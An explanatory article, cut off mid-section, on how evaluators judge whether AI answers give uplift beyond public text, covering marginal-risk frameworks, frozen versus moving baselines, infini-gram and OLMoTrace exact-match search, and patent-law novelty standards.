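# Measuring whether model answers give uplift beyond what public text already contains

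## What it means for an answer to add to public text

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm. AI companies and government institutes run these tests mainly on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks, and companies use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for these risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

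A model may know a great deal of chemistry without making anyone more dangerous, because textbooks contain the same chemistry. Evaluators therefore look for uplift, the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with what they could do without it. The comparison needs a baseline, meaning the tools and sources the person is assumed to have anyway, such as a search engine. In its simplest form uplift is a subtraction:

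uplift = success with the model and the baseline tools − success with the baseline tools alone

"Success" here can mean the share of people who finish a task, their speed, or the cost. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk that existing technologies already pose. It is a broader notion than uplift because it depends on uplift and also on how many people want to do harm and what defences they would meet.

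### Three questions about one answer

People often dismiss a worrying answer by saying it is "all on the internet anyway". This can mean at least three different things, as a harmless example shows.

Suppose the owner of a 1960s transistor radio tells a model that the sound fades after ten minutes and returns once the set has cooled. The model replies that the cause is probably a germanium transistor in the output stage, since germanium parts leak more current as they warm, and it suggests a modern replacement.

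The wording question is whether anyone has already published these words. Probably nobody has, because the model composed the sentences for this owner. The content question is whether anyone has already published the same information in any words. Someone may well have, since the maker's service manual could give the same diagnosis in different language. The uplift question is whether the owner can now do something they could not do before, which depends on the owner. The answer may enable a beginner to fix the radio, but it gives no uplift to someone who repairs radios for a living.

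An answer can also help someone without containing anything new. Suppose the model repeats, word for word, a paragraph from a scanned manual in a collector's archive. The manual lists the fault under a technical name that the radio's owner would never have searched for. Neither the wording nor the content is new, but the owner uses the answer to fix the radio that afternoon. The model might instead make a true, unpublished observation about the colour of the wiring that doesn't help with the repair.

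The hardest case is an answer assembled from scattered facts. The manual's circuit diagram shows which transistor drives the loudspeaker, an electronics textbook explains how germanium behaves when warm, and a data sheet lists the ratings of a modern part. No page states that this part will fix this radio. Combining facts from separate sources into a conclusion that none of them states is called synthesis. The answer to the content question then depends on whether one counts the facts, which were all public, or the conclusion, which was not. Anyone who writes a rule about public information has to choose between the two, and two Californian AI bills did so in their definitions of publicly accessible information.

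Measuring uplift takes far more work than checking text because it requires human participants. Researchers usually compare a group using a model with a group using only the internet. Checking an answer against public text gives indirect evidence, since a newly worded answer may not provide uplift and one whose content is already public still might.

### Marginal risk in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) tried to clarify a dispute that had mixed these questions together. The dispute was about open foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Some researchers had shown that such models could give accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens. Others replied that the information was already on the internet. Both observations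 can be true, but neither measures marginal risk.

The framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security and has six steps.

1. Threat identification: the analyst names the harm, the way someone would carry it out, and the likely attackers and their resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Existing risk: the analyst describes how much of this harm society already faces without open models.
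3. Existing defences: these may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: the analyst compares what the model makes possible with the findings of steps 2 and 3. A model that supplies biological information available on Wikipedia merely duplicates an existing risk.
5. Ease of defending against new risks: defenders will adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
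6. Uncertainty and assumptions: the analyst states what the conclusion takes for granted, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become.

Public text becomes relevant at step 4. The Wikipedia example is easy because a single well-known source already has the information. It does not show what to do when the facts are spread across six articles that nobody has read together.

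Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two threats in full and reached opposite conclusions. Attackers could already search software for flaws automatically with tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in doing this with open models, and defenders could use the same technology, so they rated the marginal risk as low. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open models could be tuned to depict a particular person, and a tuned model was much easier for a non-expert to use. The researchers would have missed this risk if they had checked only whether such images were already possible.

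The low rating for software flaws, given in February 2024, was based on a stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. Astra is a closed model, so the disclosure does not overturn a finding about open models, but it does suggest that any rating of marginal risk should include the date it was made.

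Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against the six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. The study on biological weapons, for example, gave no evidence for step 4. A study with such a gap has not, on its own, demonstrated added risk, though they note that the gap does not make the study wrong.

The framework sets out what an analyst has to show, but not how much marginal risk is too much. Two people could agree on all six steps and still disagree about whether to publish the model. Its creators say that it is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it has no way to weigh the added benefits of a release against the added risks, or to account for what is lost by not releasing.

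### The baselines in official documents

Kapoor and colleagues also leave the choice of baseline open. An analyst can compare a model with the status quo, a more restricted release of the same model, or some hypothetical alternative, but an organisation that writes rules for itself has to choose among them.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what that person could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT launched. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release.

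OpenAI uses the same year in its test for which risks to track. One of the five conditions is that the risk be "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the outcome using existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021") but no frontier AI. OpenAI counts the scale, the type of attacker and the cost as part of the outcome, so a harm that only experts could cause in 2021 still counts as net new if beginners can cause it with a model. The wording is a little loose, because the condition is about what is "currently" possible but gives 2021 as an example.

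OpenAI has since announced, in August 2026, that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that a rewrite was under way. But the year seems unchanged so far. No replacement appears to have come out by early December, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has sections on High and Critical biological capabilities.

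A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, repeats the 2021 baseline in the second of its three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The lowest tier instead covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", or minor uplift to experts. One of OpenAI's examples for this tier is a model that aggregates public information "within distinct domains". A model moves up from this tier when its help resembles a conversation with a specialist and would be hard for a non-specialist to get from the open internet or from manuals. This partly addresses the problem of scattered facts, by giving little weight to gathering them within one field and a lot to how hard the information is to find. The examples do not mention joining facts across fields.

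The U.S. government's draft guidance uses a baseline that changes over time. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of a voluntary guideline, NIST AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers the "additional or novel" misuse risk that a model introduces, so an increase in an existing danger counts as well as a new kind of danger. The draft advises developers to assess marginal risk against the tools attackers already have, including "existing models or other digital tools", and to revise their estimates when the wider world becomes more or less vulnerable. The baseline therefore includes earlier chatbots, which OpenAI's 2021 comparison leaves out.

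### Frozen and moving baselines

The choice can reverse a result. In an invented example about radio repair, 20 out of 100 beginners can fix their set with the tools of 2021. Four models then appear, a year apart, and with them the number rises to 30, 40, 50 and 60. A rule requires safeguards for any model with an uplift of 25 or more.

| Model | Beginners who succeed | Uplift over 2021 tools | Uplift over the previous best tools |
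|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 40 in 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Third | 50 in 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Fourth | 60 in 100 | 40 | 10 |

The third model exceeds the threshold when measured against the frozen baseline, but no model exceeds it against the moving baseline, even though the success rate has tripled. The uplift over the frozen baseline is always the sum of the uplifts over the moving one, so small steps can add up to a large change that doesn't show up in any single assessment against the moving baseline.

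The frozen baseline also has a fault, which is that it credits a new model with help that earlier models already provide. Suppose a fifth model helps 55 in 100 beginners get a radio working. Its uplift over the 2021 baseline is 35, well above the line, but anyone can already do better with the fourth model, so holding back the fifth would not change how many radios work. A frozen baseline measures how much has changed since a given date, while a moving baseline measures what one more release would change.

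Public text is also changing, partly because models write some of it. Suppose someone posts the second model's advice about germanium transistors on a hobby forum, where a beginner with only a search engine can find it. The moving baseline rises and the next model's uplift shrinks, even though the knowledge originally came from a model. The post also affects the other two questions, because a later model that gives the same advice will be repeating public content, and perhaps public wording.

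A cut-off date blocks that loop, but it also excludes everything people have published since then without help from AI. The newest model would therefore get credit for repeating advice from a 2024 repair handbook. A comparison with 2021 is also hard to run, because today's search engines return today's pages and volunteers remember what they have read. Evaluators have to reconstruct or estimate it instead.

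### Whether marginal risk is the right measure

One argument for comparing model answers with public text is that a rule based only on the information a model contains would also classify a good library as dangerous. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than a foundation model, and that controls on physical materials may affect the danger more than a model's answers do. Kapoor and colleagues add that the comparison stops critics from treating every alarming output as a new threat, and stops companies from assuming that a closed model is safe merely because it is closed.

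Critics object to what the measure leaves out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's rules cover only specific, named and measurable dangers, because a threat has to pass every one of several tests, including "net new". Kapoor and colleagues concede that this is partly true of their own framework, which does not cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. Another objection, based on the table above, is that a society can reach a dangerous place through steps that each looked negligible.

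That last objection seems decisive against using a moving baseline alone, but much weaker against the idea of marginal risk, because marginal risk can also be measured against a frozen baseline. Much of the disagreement is about which comparison to make, and the rest is about the burden of proof. The institute's draft lists reasons why good measurements are scarce: testers cannot faithfully imitate an attacker's skills and resources, the most realistic experiments may be too dangerous or unethical to run, and results on one task may not carry over to another. The evidence will therefore often be inconclusive, which favours release if critics must prove that a model adds risk, and restraint if the developer must rule the risk out.

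When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the reasoning version could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for the High level as a precaution.

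## Searching the training text for exact matches: infini-gram and OLMoTrace

A computer can check, without human help, whether the wording of a model's answer appears in a corpus, which is a fixed and searchable collection of text. This method, called exact corpus lookup, lists every place where the same words occur in the same order. A word processor finds a phrase by scanning the document from beginning to end, but that would take far too long with the training data of a large language model, which runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

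*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) describes a search engine that counts how often a phrase of any length occurs in 1.4 trillion tokens, in less than 20 milliseconds on average. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) presents a tool that uses this engine to show which parts of a chatbot's answer occur word for word in the chatbot's training data. Jiacheng Liu is the first author of both papers, and most of the work took place at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that publishes its models together with their training data.

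Infini-gram and OLMoTrace were built for purposes other than misuse evaluation. Infini-gram's makers wanted to study large text collections and improve the predictions of language models. In an appendix, they suggest other uses, including finding plagiarism and removing personal data from a corpus, but not judging whether an answer is dangerous. OLMoTrace is meant to help users understand why a model gives the answers it does. Neither tool's makers tested it as a way to show that an answer adds nothing to public text.

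### Counting phrases with a suffix array

Both systems depend on a suffix array, a sorted list of all the places in a text where one could start reading. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the toy string "aabaca". A suffix is whatever remains of the string from some starting point to the end, so six letters give six suffixes. Numbering the positions from 0 and sorting the suffixes alphabetically gives this list:

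| Rank | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 5 |
| 1 | aabaca | 0 |
| 2 | abaca | 1 |
| 3 | aca | 3 |
| 4 | baca | 2 |
| 5 | ca | 4 |

The suffix array is the last column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The computer stores only these numbers and the original string, because it can read any suffix by jumping to its starting position.

Each occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count "a", the computer finds the first and last ranks whose suffixes begin with "a". These are 0 and 3, so "a" occurs four times, and the array also gives the positions. Only the suffix at rank 2 begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once, at position 1. The phrase "ad" would sort between "aca" and "baca", which are adjacent in the array, so its count is zero.

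The computer finds these ranks by binary search. It checks whether the phrase would come before or after the middle entry in the list, discards the other half and repeats. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 steps, and doubling the text adds one more.

Infini-gram builds its suffix array from tokens instead of letters. Each token takes two bytes and its entry in the array another five, so the index for RedPajama, an open dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, fills about 10 terabytes. One machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. Earlier systems stored a table of counts for every distinct phrase, which grows so quickly with phrase length that their builders usually stopped at five tokens. A five-token table for RedPajama would fill 28 terabytes. The suffix array has no such limit, and counting a phrase of 1,000 tokens takes about as long as counting one of five. The researchers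 indexed four open corpora this way, totaling 5 trillion tokens.

### From counts to predictions

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. Counts of n-grams are enough to make a simple language model, which predicts the next token from the few before it:

P(next token | last n − 1 tokens) = count(last n − 1 tokens followed by the next token) ÷ count(last n − 1 tokens)

In the string "aabaca", with n = 2, the probability that "b" follows "a" is the count of "ab" divided by the count of "a", or 1/4. With n = 3, the probability that "a" follows "ab" is the count of "aba" divided by the count of "ab", or 1.

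A longer context is more informative but also rarer, and a long enough one does not appear in the corpus at all. The usual remedy is backoff, in which the model drops the earliest token of the context and recomputes the estimate whenever the count in the numerator is zero. Because backoff adjusts each estimate separately, the probabilities may no longer add up to 1. For example, "a" has a probability of 1 after "ab". Neither "b" nor "c" ever follows "ab" or "b", so each backs off to its share of the whole string, 1/6. The three probabilities add up to 4/3, so the modeller has to scale them down.

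The ∞-gram ("infinity-gram") model of Liu and colleagues backs off only when the bottom count is zero. It takes everything written so far, finds the longest ending of it that occurs in the corpus, and uses that ending as the context for every candidate:

P∞(next token | all earlier tokens) = count(longest matching ending followed by the next token) ÷ count(longest matching ending)

effective n = 1 + the number of tokens in the longest matching ending

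Suppose the text so far is "cab". The string "aabaca" contains "ab" but not "cab", so the effective n is 3. The model gives "a" a probability of 1 and the other letters 0. Because all candidates share one context, the probabilities add up to 1 without any correction.

For the wording question, the effective n is more useful than the probability. At any point in a text, it measures how far back the text repeats a passage in the corpus.

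### How much new writing repeats old writing

To test how well the ∞-gram predicts human writing, the researchers indexed 360 billion tokens of the Pile, an open collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They took 50 documents from each part of the Pile's held-out validation set and cut each document to 1,024 tokens. They removed from the index any document that overlapped heavily with the test documents, so the model could not look up the same page. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half.

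The ∞-gram correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written text, compared with 29% for a model limited to 5-grams. Its accuracy was above 75% when the effective n was 16 or more. For more than half of all tokens, the corpus contained only one continuation, and the human writer had used it about three-quarters of the time.

The median effective n was 7. This means that at a typical point in a document outside the index, the six preceding tokens occurred in that order somewhere in the corpus, but the seven preceding tokens did not. A six-token match is therefore normal in human writing and not a sign of copying. How much of an answer turns up in the corpus would depend on the length of the pieces checked, from nearly all of it for pieces of four or five tokens to almost none for whole paragraphs. The paper gives no threshold above which a match matters. Its appendix mentions n-gram overlap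 as a possible basis for a measure of novelty but does not define one.

The ∞-gram was much better at completing phrases than at recalling facts. It completed long words such as "hippopotamus", stock expressions such as "born in", and names that had already begun, such as "Trinity College". It was not very good at predicting the first token of a name, which requires knowing the fact. The researchers attribute this to a lack of context. Many biographies contain the words "was educated at", and the person's name may be too far back to fall within the matching ending. In the appendix, however, they report, without figures, that the ∞-gram can greatly outperform the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on LAMA, a benchmark of factual knowledge.

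They also ran the comparison on text written by language models, giving each model the first 50 tokens of a document and letting it continue. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, its text had longer matches with the corpus than human text did. More randomness shortened the matches, and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens, came closest to human writing. Larger models matched slightly more. The models in this experiment, Llama-2 and older ones, are weak by present standards, so the size of these effects may have changed. But the sampling setting changed how much of the output occurred in the corpus, even though it adds nothing to what a model has learned.

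### OLMoTrace in five steps

OLMoTrace works with Ai2's OLMo models. It first covered three of them, the largest of which, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Nearly all of this is pre-training data, mostly general text. The rest includes 34 billion tokens from a middle stage and 1.6 billion from post-training, the final stage, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. OLMoTrace is still in use. Ai2's November 2025 announcement of Olmo 3, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, describes tracing answers with it.

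Given an answer, the system works as follows.

1. It finds the maximal matching spans. A span is a stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. It may not run past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word. It is maximal if no longer span that meets these conditions contains it.
2. It keeps the most distinctive spans. For each span it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens, which gives the span unigram probability, and it keeps the spans with the lowest values. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, rounded up.
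3. It retrieves up to ten snippets of training documents for each remaining span. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and snippets from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they fit the user's question and the answer together, using BM25, a standard formula for scoring keyword relevance, and colours them by three levels of relevance.

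The first step takes the most computation, because an answer of 458 tokens contains more than 100,000 possible spans. With the sorted list, the computer doesn't have to check most of them. Suppose the training data is "aabaca" again and the answer is "bacab". The whole answer is not in the list, but it would belong between "baca" and "ca". The suffix that shares the longest beginning with the answer must be one of these two neighbours. Here it is "baca", so a single lookup has found the longest match from the first letter, which is four letters long. The computer does the same from each of the other letters, finding "aca", "ca", "ab" and "b", and then drops every match that lies inside another, which leaves "baca" and "ab".

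The second step favors longer spans and rarer tokens. A span of six common tokens, each making up one in 50 tokens of the training data, has a span unigram probability of about 6 in 100 billion. A span of only three tokens, each as rare as one in 100,000, has a probability of one in a quadrillion, so the system ranks the shorter span higher. During development, the researchers tried keeping the longest spans instead, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

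In a test on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use, answers averaged 458 tokens and the first three steps averaged 4.46 seconds. OLMoTrace would keep 23 spans for an answer of that length. That number depends only on the answer's length, so it doesn't measure how much of the answer is in the training data. An answer copied whole from one document might even produce fewer spans, since a span cannot run past the end of a sentence and the copy would yield roughly one per sentence.

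Liu and colleagues also measured whether the documents were relevant. A human expert scored the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The researchers then tuned the system using scores from GPT-4o, which mostly agreed with the expert's (a correlation of 0.73). With the final settings, GPT-4o's scores averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. About 63% of the first documents scored 2 or 3. The rest contained a phrase from the answer but were too broad or about something else.

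### What a match shows

The paper gives three examples of how to use the tool. In the first, an OLMo model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data. The user can then open a matching document, follow the link to the original web page and decide whether to trust it. In the second, the model writes a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace finds its line "I'm going on an adventure" in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

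In the third, the model correctly solves a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Its working includes the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace finds this calculation word for word in the post-training data. The match explains more of the model's success if this calculation is a large part of the solution.

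Art of Problem Solving's wiki page *2024 AIME I Problems/Problem 4* has the problem and several solutions. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers are drawn, and the grand prize if all four are. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. There are 90 draws that match exactly two of her numbers, 24 that match three and one that matches all four, which makes 115 winning draws. One of these wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. The examination answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 1 + 115 = 116.

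The number 210 is the total number of possible draws. In the first solution on the page, it appears in both the numerator and denominator of a fraction and cancels out, and the second solution never mentions it. The match is therefore with routine arithmetic that a student can skip. To solve the problem, a student has to see that they need to count the draws with two, three and four matching numbers and compare them with the one draw that matches all four. The match on 210 is not evidence of whether the training data contained a full solution.

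The same thing can happen with any answer that has several steps. Each step may appear word for word in thousands of documents while no document combines those steps in the order that solves the problem.

OLMoTrace's display can make this harder to notice. In the toy example, the two remaining spans, "baca" and "ab", overlap in one letter. If both pass the filter, the fourth step joins them into a single highlight, "bacab", which does not occur in the training data. With real text, phrases from different documents can likewise merge into one highlight. The highlight doesn't show that no single source has the whole passage, but a careful user can find this out from the documents, which the tool lists separately.

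The radio diagnosis from the previous section draws on a service manual, a textbook and a data sheet. If the answer borrows a phrase from each, OLMoTrace can find all three phrases and list the documents, but the result would look much the same if the manual contained the complete diagnosis. Infini-gram is more useful here because it can search for documents that contain several phrases at once. If no single document contains the name of the old transistor, the description of the fault and the name of the modern part, then probably nobody in that corpus has connected the three in those words. But a document that does contain all three might still be a parts catalogue that never connects them.

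The OLMoTrace paper warns users not to treat the retrieved documents as having caused the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. Both warnings matter for an argument about public text.

The warning about support follows from how the search works, because an exact match ignores the surrounding words. For example, a search for "the output transistor is at fault" would match the sentence "many beginners wrongly assume that the output transistor is at fault". That sentence rejects the diagnosis, so counting it as a public source for the diagnosis would be a mistake.

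A model may have learned a common phrase from any of thousands of documents, or worked it out from others that never use it, so a match does not establish what caused the answer. The paper offers only a heuristic, that training texts which share wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, goes further. It labels OLMoTrace's matches for a Chinese sentence "influential samples" and describes them as the sentence's memorised origins. The survey also explains influence functions, which do address influence, by estimating how a model's predictions would change if one training example counted slightly more. Liu and colleagues considered this approach and judged that it would take too much computation for trillions of tokens.

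### What a missing match shows

Suppose the service manual describes the radio's fault as "thermal runaway in the output pair", while the model writes that the transistors leak more current as they warm up until the sound fades. A repairer would recognise the same diagnosis, but the descriptions share hardly any words. An exact search for the model's sentence would therefore miss the manual, and the answer would look new even though its content had been in print for sixty years. The search would also miss a manual in another language.

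Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested how well OLMoTrace's method finds the original of a piece of computer code after small changes. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and replaced some of the recurring words, such as variable names, with random strings, leaving the structure of the code the same. They then used the method to search for each fragment's original and scored it by the original's rank in the results. A method scores 100 if the original always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

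With fragments of seven tokens, OLMoTrace scored 26.1 and the researchers' own tool scored 10.5. With 60 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 44.3 and the researchers' tool scored 89.6. A longer fragment should be easier to identify, but it also contains more changed names, and each one breaks the match, leaving only short pieces that many files share. The researchers' tool compares overall similarity, so each change affects it much less.

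They call the experiment preliminary, and they had a competing tool to promote. Their tool's scores also appear to come from a run in which only about half of the fragments had gone through the renaming procedure, which would inflate them. The bias is probably small, since raising the renaming rate from 10% to 60% in a separate test lowered the tool's score by only four points. The experiment covers code, not prose, which gives a writer far more freedom to change the words. Checkers that compare research proposals with earlier papers have the same difficulty, and one test of them uses disguised versions of known papers.

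An exact search can miss public information. If an evaluator treats every missing match as new information, these errors will all inflate the estimate of what the model adds.

### Why a training corpus is not public text

Uplift depends on what a person could have found without the model. Even a perfect search of the training data would show only whether the model was trained on the same words, which is a slightly different question.

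A great deal of public text is missing from any training corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, note that developers train models on samples of much larger web collections such as Common Crawl. They built a more compact index than infini-gram's and made 46 terabytes of text searchable. This included 28 terabytes from three Common Crawl releases in early 2025, while all of Common Crawl is about 1,000 terabytes. Crawlers also skip some pages on purpose. Anthropic (2026) states in its training summary for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers respect paywalls, password protection and CAPTCHAs. A person with a subscription or a library card can read many of the pages these crawlers skip, as well as printed books that nobody has scanned.

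Training data also includes text that isn't public. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists private datasets and synthetic data generated by other models alongside public web pages. OpenAI's similar list for GPT-6 Astra includes data from partnerships and text that people wrote for training. An answer could match one of these non-public documents word for word and still tell a user something they could not have found with a search engine. OLMo's training data is public, but the arithmetic match came from a post-training dataset, where a student would not look for help.

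The OLMoTrace paper compares its tool with a feature in Google's Gemini app that highlights parts of an answer and shows similar results from Google Search. Liu and colleagues consider the Gemini feature less useful for scientific exploration, because the search results keep changing and are not the data that Gemini learned from. For measuring uplift, the Gemini feature would be more useful, because the baseline is usually assumed to be a person with a search engine.

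The date of the corpus also matters. The Pile dates from 2020, so any phrase in it was written before the 2021 cut-off in OpenAI's framework. Crawls from 2025 also contain text that chatbots wrote, which counts as public only under a moving baseline.

Even when the text is public, old enough and in the corpus, an exact match can establish that a passage exists but not that anyone without the model would have found it. Infini-gram can find a phrase among trillions of tokens, but the person searching must already have the phrase from the model's answer. Someone without the model has only the question, like the radio owner who did not know the manual's technical name for the fault.

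### Searching the data of closed models

OLMoTrace can work with any model, but whoever runs it needs the full training data, which outsiders don't have for the most capable models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their main models as of May 2025. Five of its 100 indicators cover the properties of the training data: its size, languages and subject areas, whether any outside party has direct access to it, and whether others could rebuild it from the description. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero on all five, and only IBM scored on every one.

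Companies have published a little more since then. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, written for the European Union's AI Act, lists the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest of three size ranges. That is over twice the size of the OLMo corpus. But nobody can use a size range and a list of content types to check whether a given sentence is in the data.

An outsider can still search an open corpus for a closed model's answer. A match shows that the words occur in that corpus, which is some evidence that they were publicly available, whether or not the model trained on them. The absence of a match means even less than it does for an OLMo model, because the words may be in the closed model's larger training corpus, which outsiders can't search.

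Exact lookup works best for text with fixed wording, such as test questions, which people copy from site to site unchanged. Xu and colleagues cut the questions of 24 widely used AI benchmarks into overlapping 50-character pieces and searched their corpora for them. They classed a question as "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces occurred. Twelve of the benchmarks had a significant number of dirty questions, including up to 40% of the entries in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Most of the dirty questions appeared together with the correct answer, so a model trained on those pages could score well from memory.

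The same problem could affect a dangerous-capability evaluation if its questions had leaked onto the web. A developer could check its own training data for those questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported.

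## How patent examiners decide whether something is new

Patent examiners regularly have to decide whether an invention is already public when nobody has described it in the same words. This is the content question from the first section. An exact search cannot answer it, and courts have developed detailed rules for deciding it.

A patent application includes one or more claims, each a single sentence that defines what the applicant wants to own. The examiner divides each claim into parts, called elements, and compares them with the prior art, which is what was publicly available before the relevant date. In the United States, a claim can fail this comparison in two ways. It is anticipated under Section 102 of the patent statute if one earlier source discloses every element. It is obvious under Section 103 if a skilled person would have reached it from what was known, possibly by combining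 sources.

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explains both sections to its examiners in the *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure*. The current revision dates from November 2024, according to the USPTO's *mpep 0005 change summary* (2024). The manual summarises the statute and the judgments that interpret it, but is not itself law. Most of those judgments come from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, and its predecessor, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals.

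### What counts as publicly available

The USPTO manual's chapter on section 102, *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), lists what can defeat a claim: earlier patents, printed publications, public use, sales, and anything "otherwise available to the public" before the effective filing date, which is usually the day the applicant first filed the claim. Public use and sales count anywhere in the world.

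Each claim is therefore judged against a baseline fixed at its filing date. An application filed a year later faces an extra year of prior art. Documents published after the filing date generally do not count, but a U.S. patent or published application that names another inventor can count from the day it was effectively filed, even if the public could not read it until later. Examiners also disregard the inventor's own disclosures from the year before filing. Neither exception would make sense in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because nobody can use a document that is still secret, and information is still public if its discoverer published it last month.

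A document counts as a printed publication only if people interested and ordinarily skilled in the subject could find it with reasonable diligence, according to the USPTO's *“Printed Publications” as Prior Art* (2024). In *In re Hall* (1986), a doctoral thesis counted because the university library would have catalogued and shelved it in the usual way. In *In re Cronyn* (1989), student theses did not count because the only index was a set of cards in a shoebox, filed by the students' names. In *Acceleration Bay v. Activision Blizzard* (2018), the court held that a technical report on a website was not a printed publication. The site listed reports only by author or year and its keyword search was unreliable, so a skilled person might have had to skim hundreds of titles to find the report.

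A short public display can be enough to make a document count as prior art. In *In re Klopfenstein* (2004), researchers had shown 14 slides on poster boards at two industry events, for about three days in total. The slides counted because experts could see them and nothing stopped anyone from copying them. Once a document is accessible, the examiner does not have to show that anybody read it.

This standard is closer to what an evaluator needs than a search of a training corpus. If a web crawler had copied the report in *Acceleration Bay*, an exact search would have found it, although the court decided that a diligent researcher would not. A catalogued thesis counts as public even if no crawler has ever copied it. But the standard assumes a skilled searcher. A radio repairer who knows the technical name for a fault can look it up in a catalogue of service manuals, so patent law would treat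 the manual as public even though the radio's owner might never find it.

Examiners also have to prove when a web page went online. They can rely on timestamps from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old versions of websites, unless the applicant shows that the timestamps are wrong. Without evidence of when a page went online, they cannot use it as prior art. Evaluators who want to reconstruct the internet of 2021 would need similar evidence.

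### Anticipation step by step

An examiner can reject a claim as not new only if a single source contains every element of the claim, either expressly or inherently. This basic rule comes from *Verdegaal Bros. v. Union Oil* (1987), quoted in BlueIron's *MPEP § 2131* (2026), a patent firm's annotated copy of part of the examiners' manual. The examiner's work can be divided into four steps.

1. The examiner gives the claim its broadest reasonable meaning. If the claim covers several alternatives, a source that describes one of them is enough. In *Brown v. 3M* (2001), a claim covered a way of handling computer dates with years written in two, three or four digits, and an earlier system for two-digit years defeated it.
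2. The examiner looks for one source that contains all the elements. Under *In re Bond* (1990), it does not have to use the same terms as the claim.
3. The examiner checks that the source arranges or combines the elements in the same way as the claim.
4. The source must also be enabling, which means that a skilled person could make the invention from it without undue experimentation.

An examiner following these steps could match the manual's phrase "thermal runaway in the output pair" with a model's plain description of the same fault, while an exact search would miss the match.

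Under the arrangement requirement, a document that contains two facts does not disclose their combination unless it also connects them. *Chapter §7.02 Anticipation*, part of a legal treatise, describes a case in which a lower court found anticipation by combining parts of two separate protocols from the same document. The Federal Circuit reversed the decision because the differences from the claimed system, though slight, raised a question of obviousness rather than anticipation.

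Examiners may sometimes cite other documents in an anticipation rejection, for instance to prove that the main source is enabling. According to another page of the manual copied by BlueIron, they may also use outside evidence to explain a term in the main source, but not to expand its meaning.

### Naming something and enabling someone to make it

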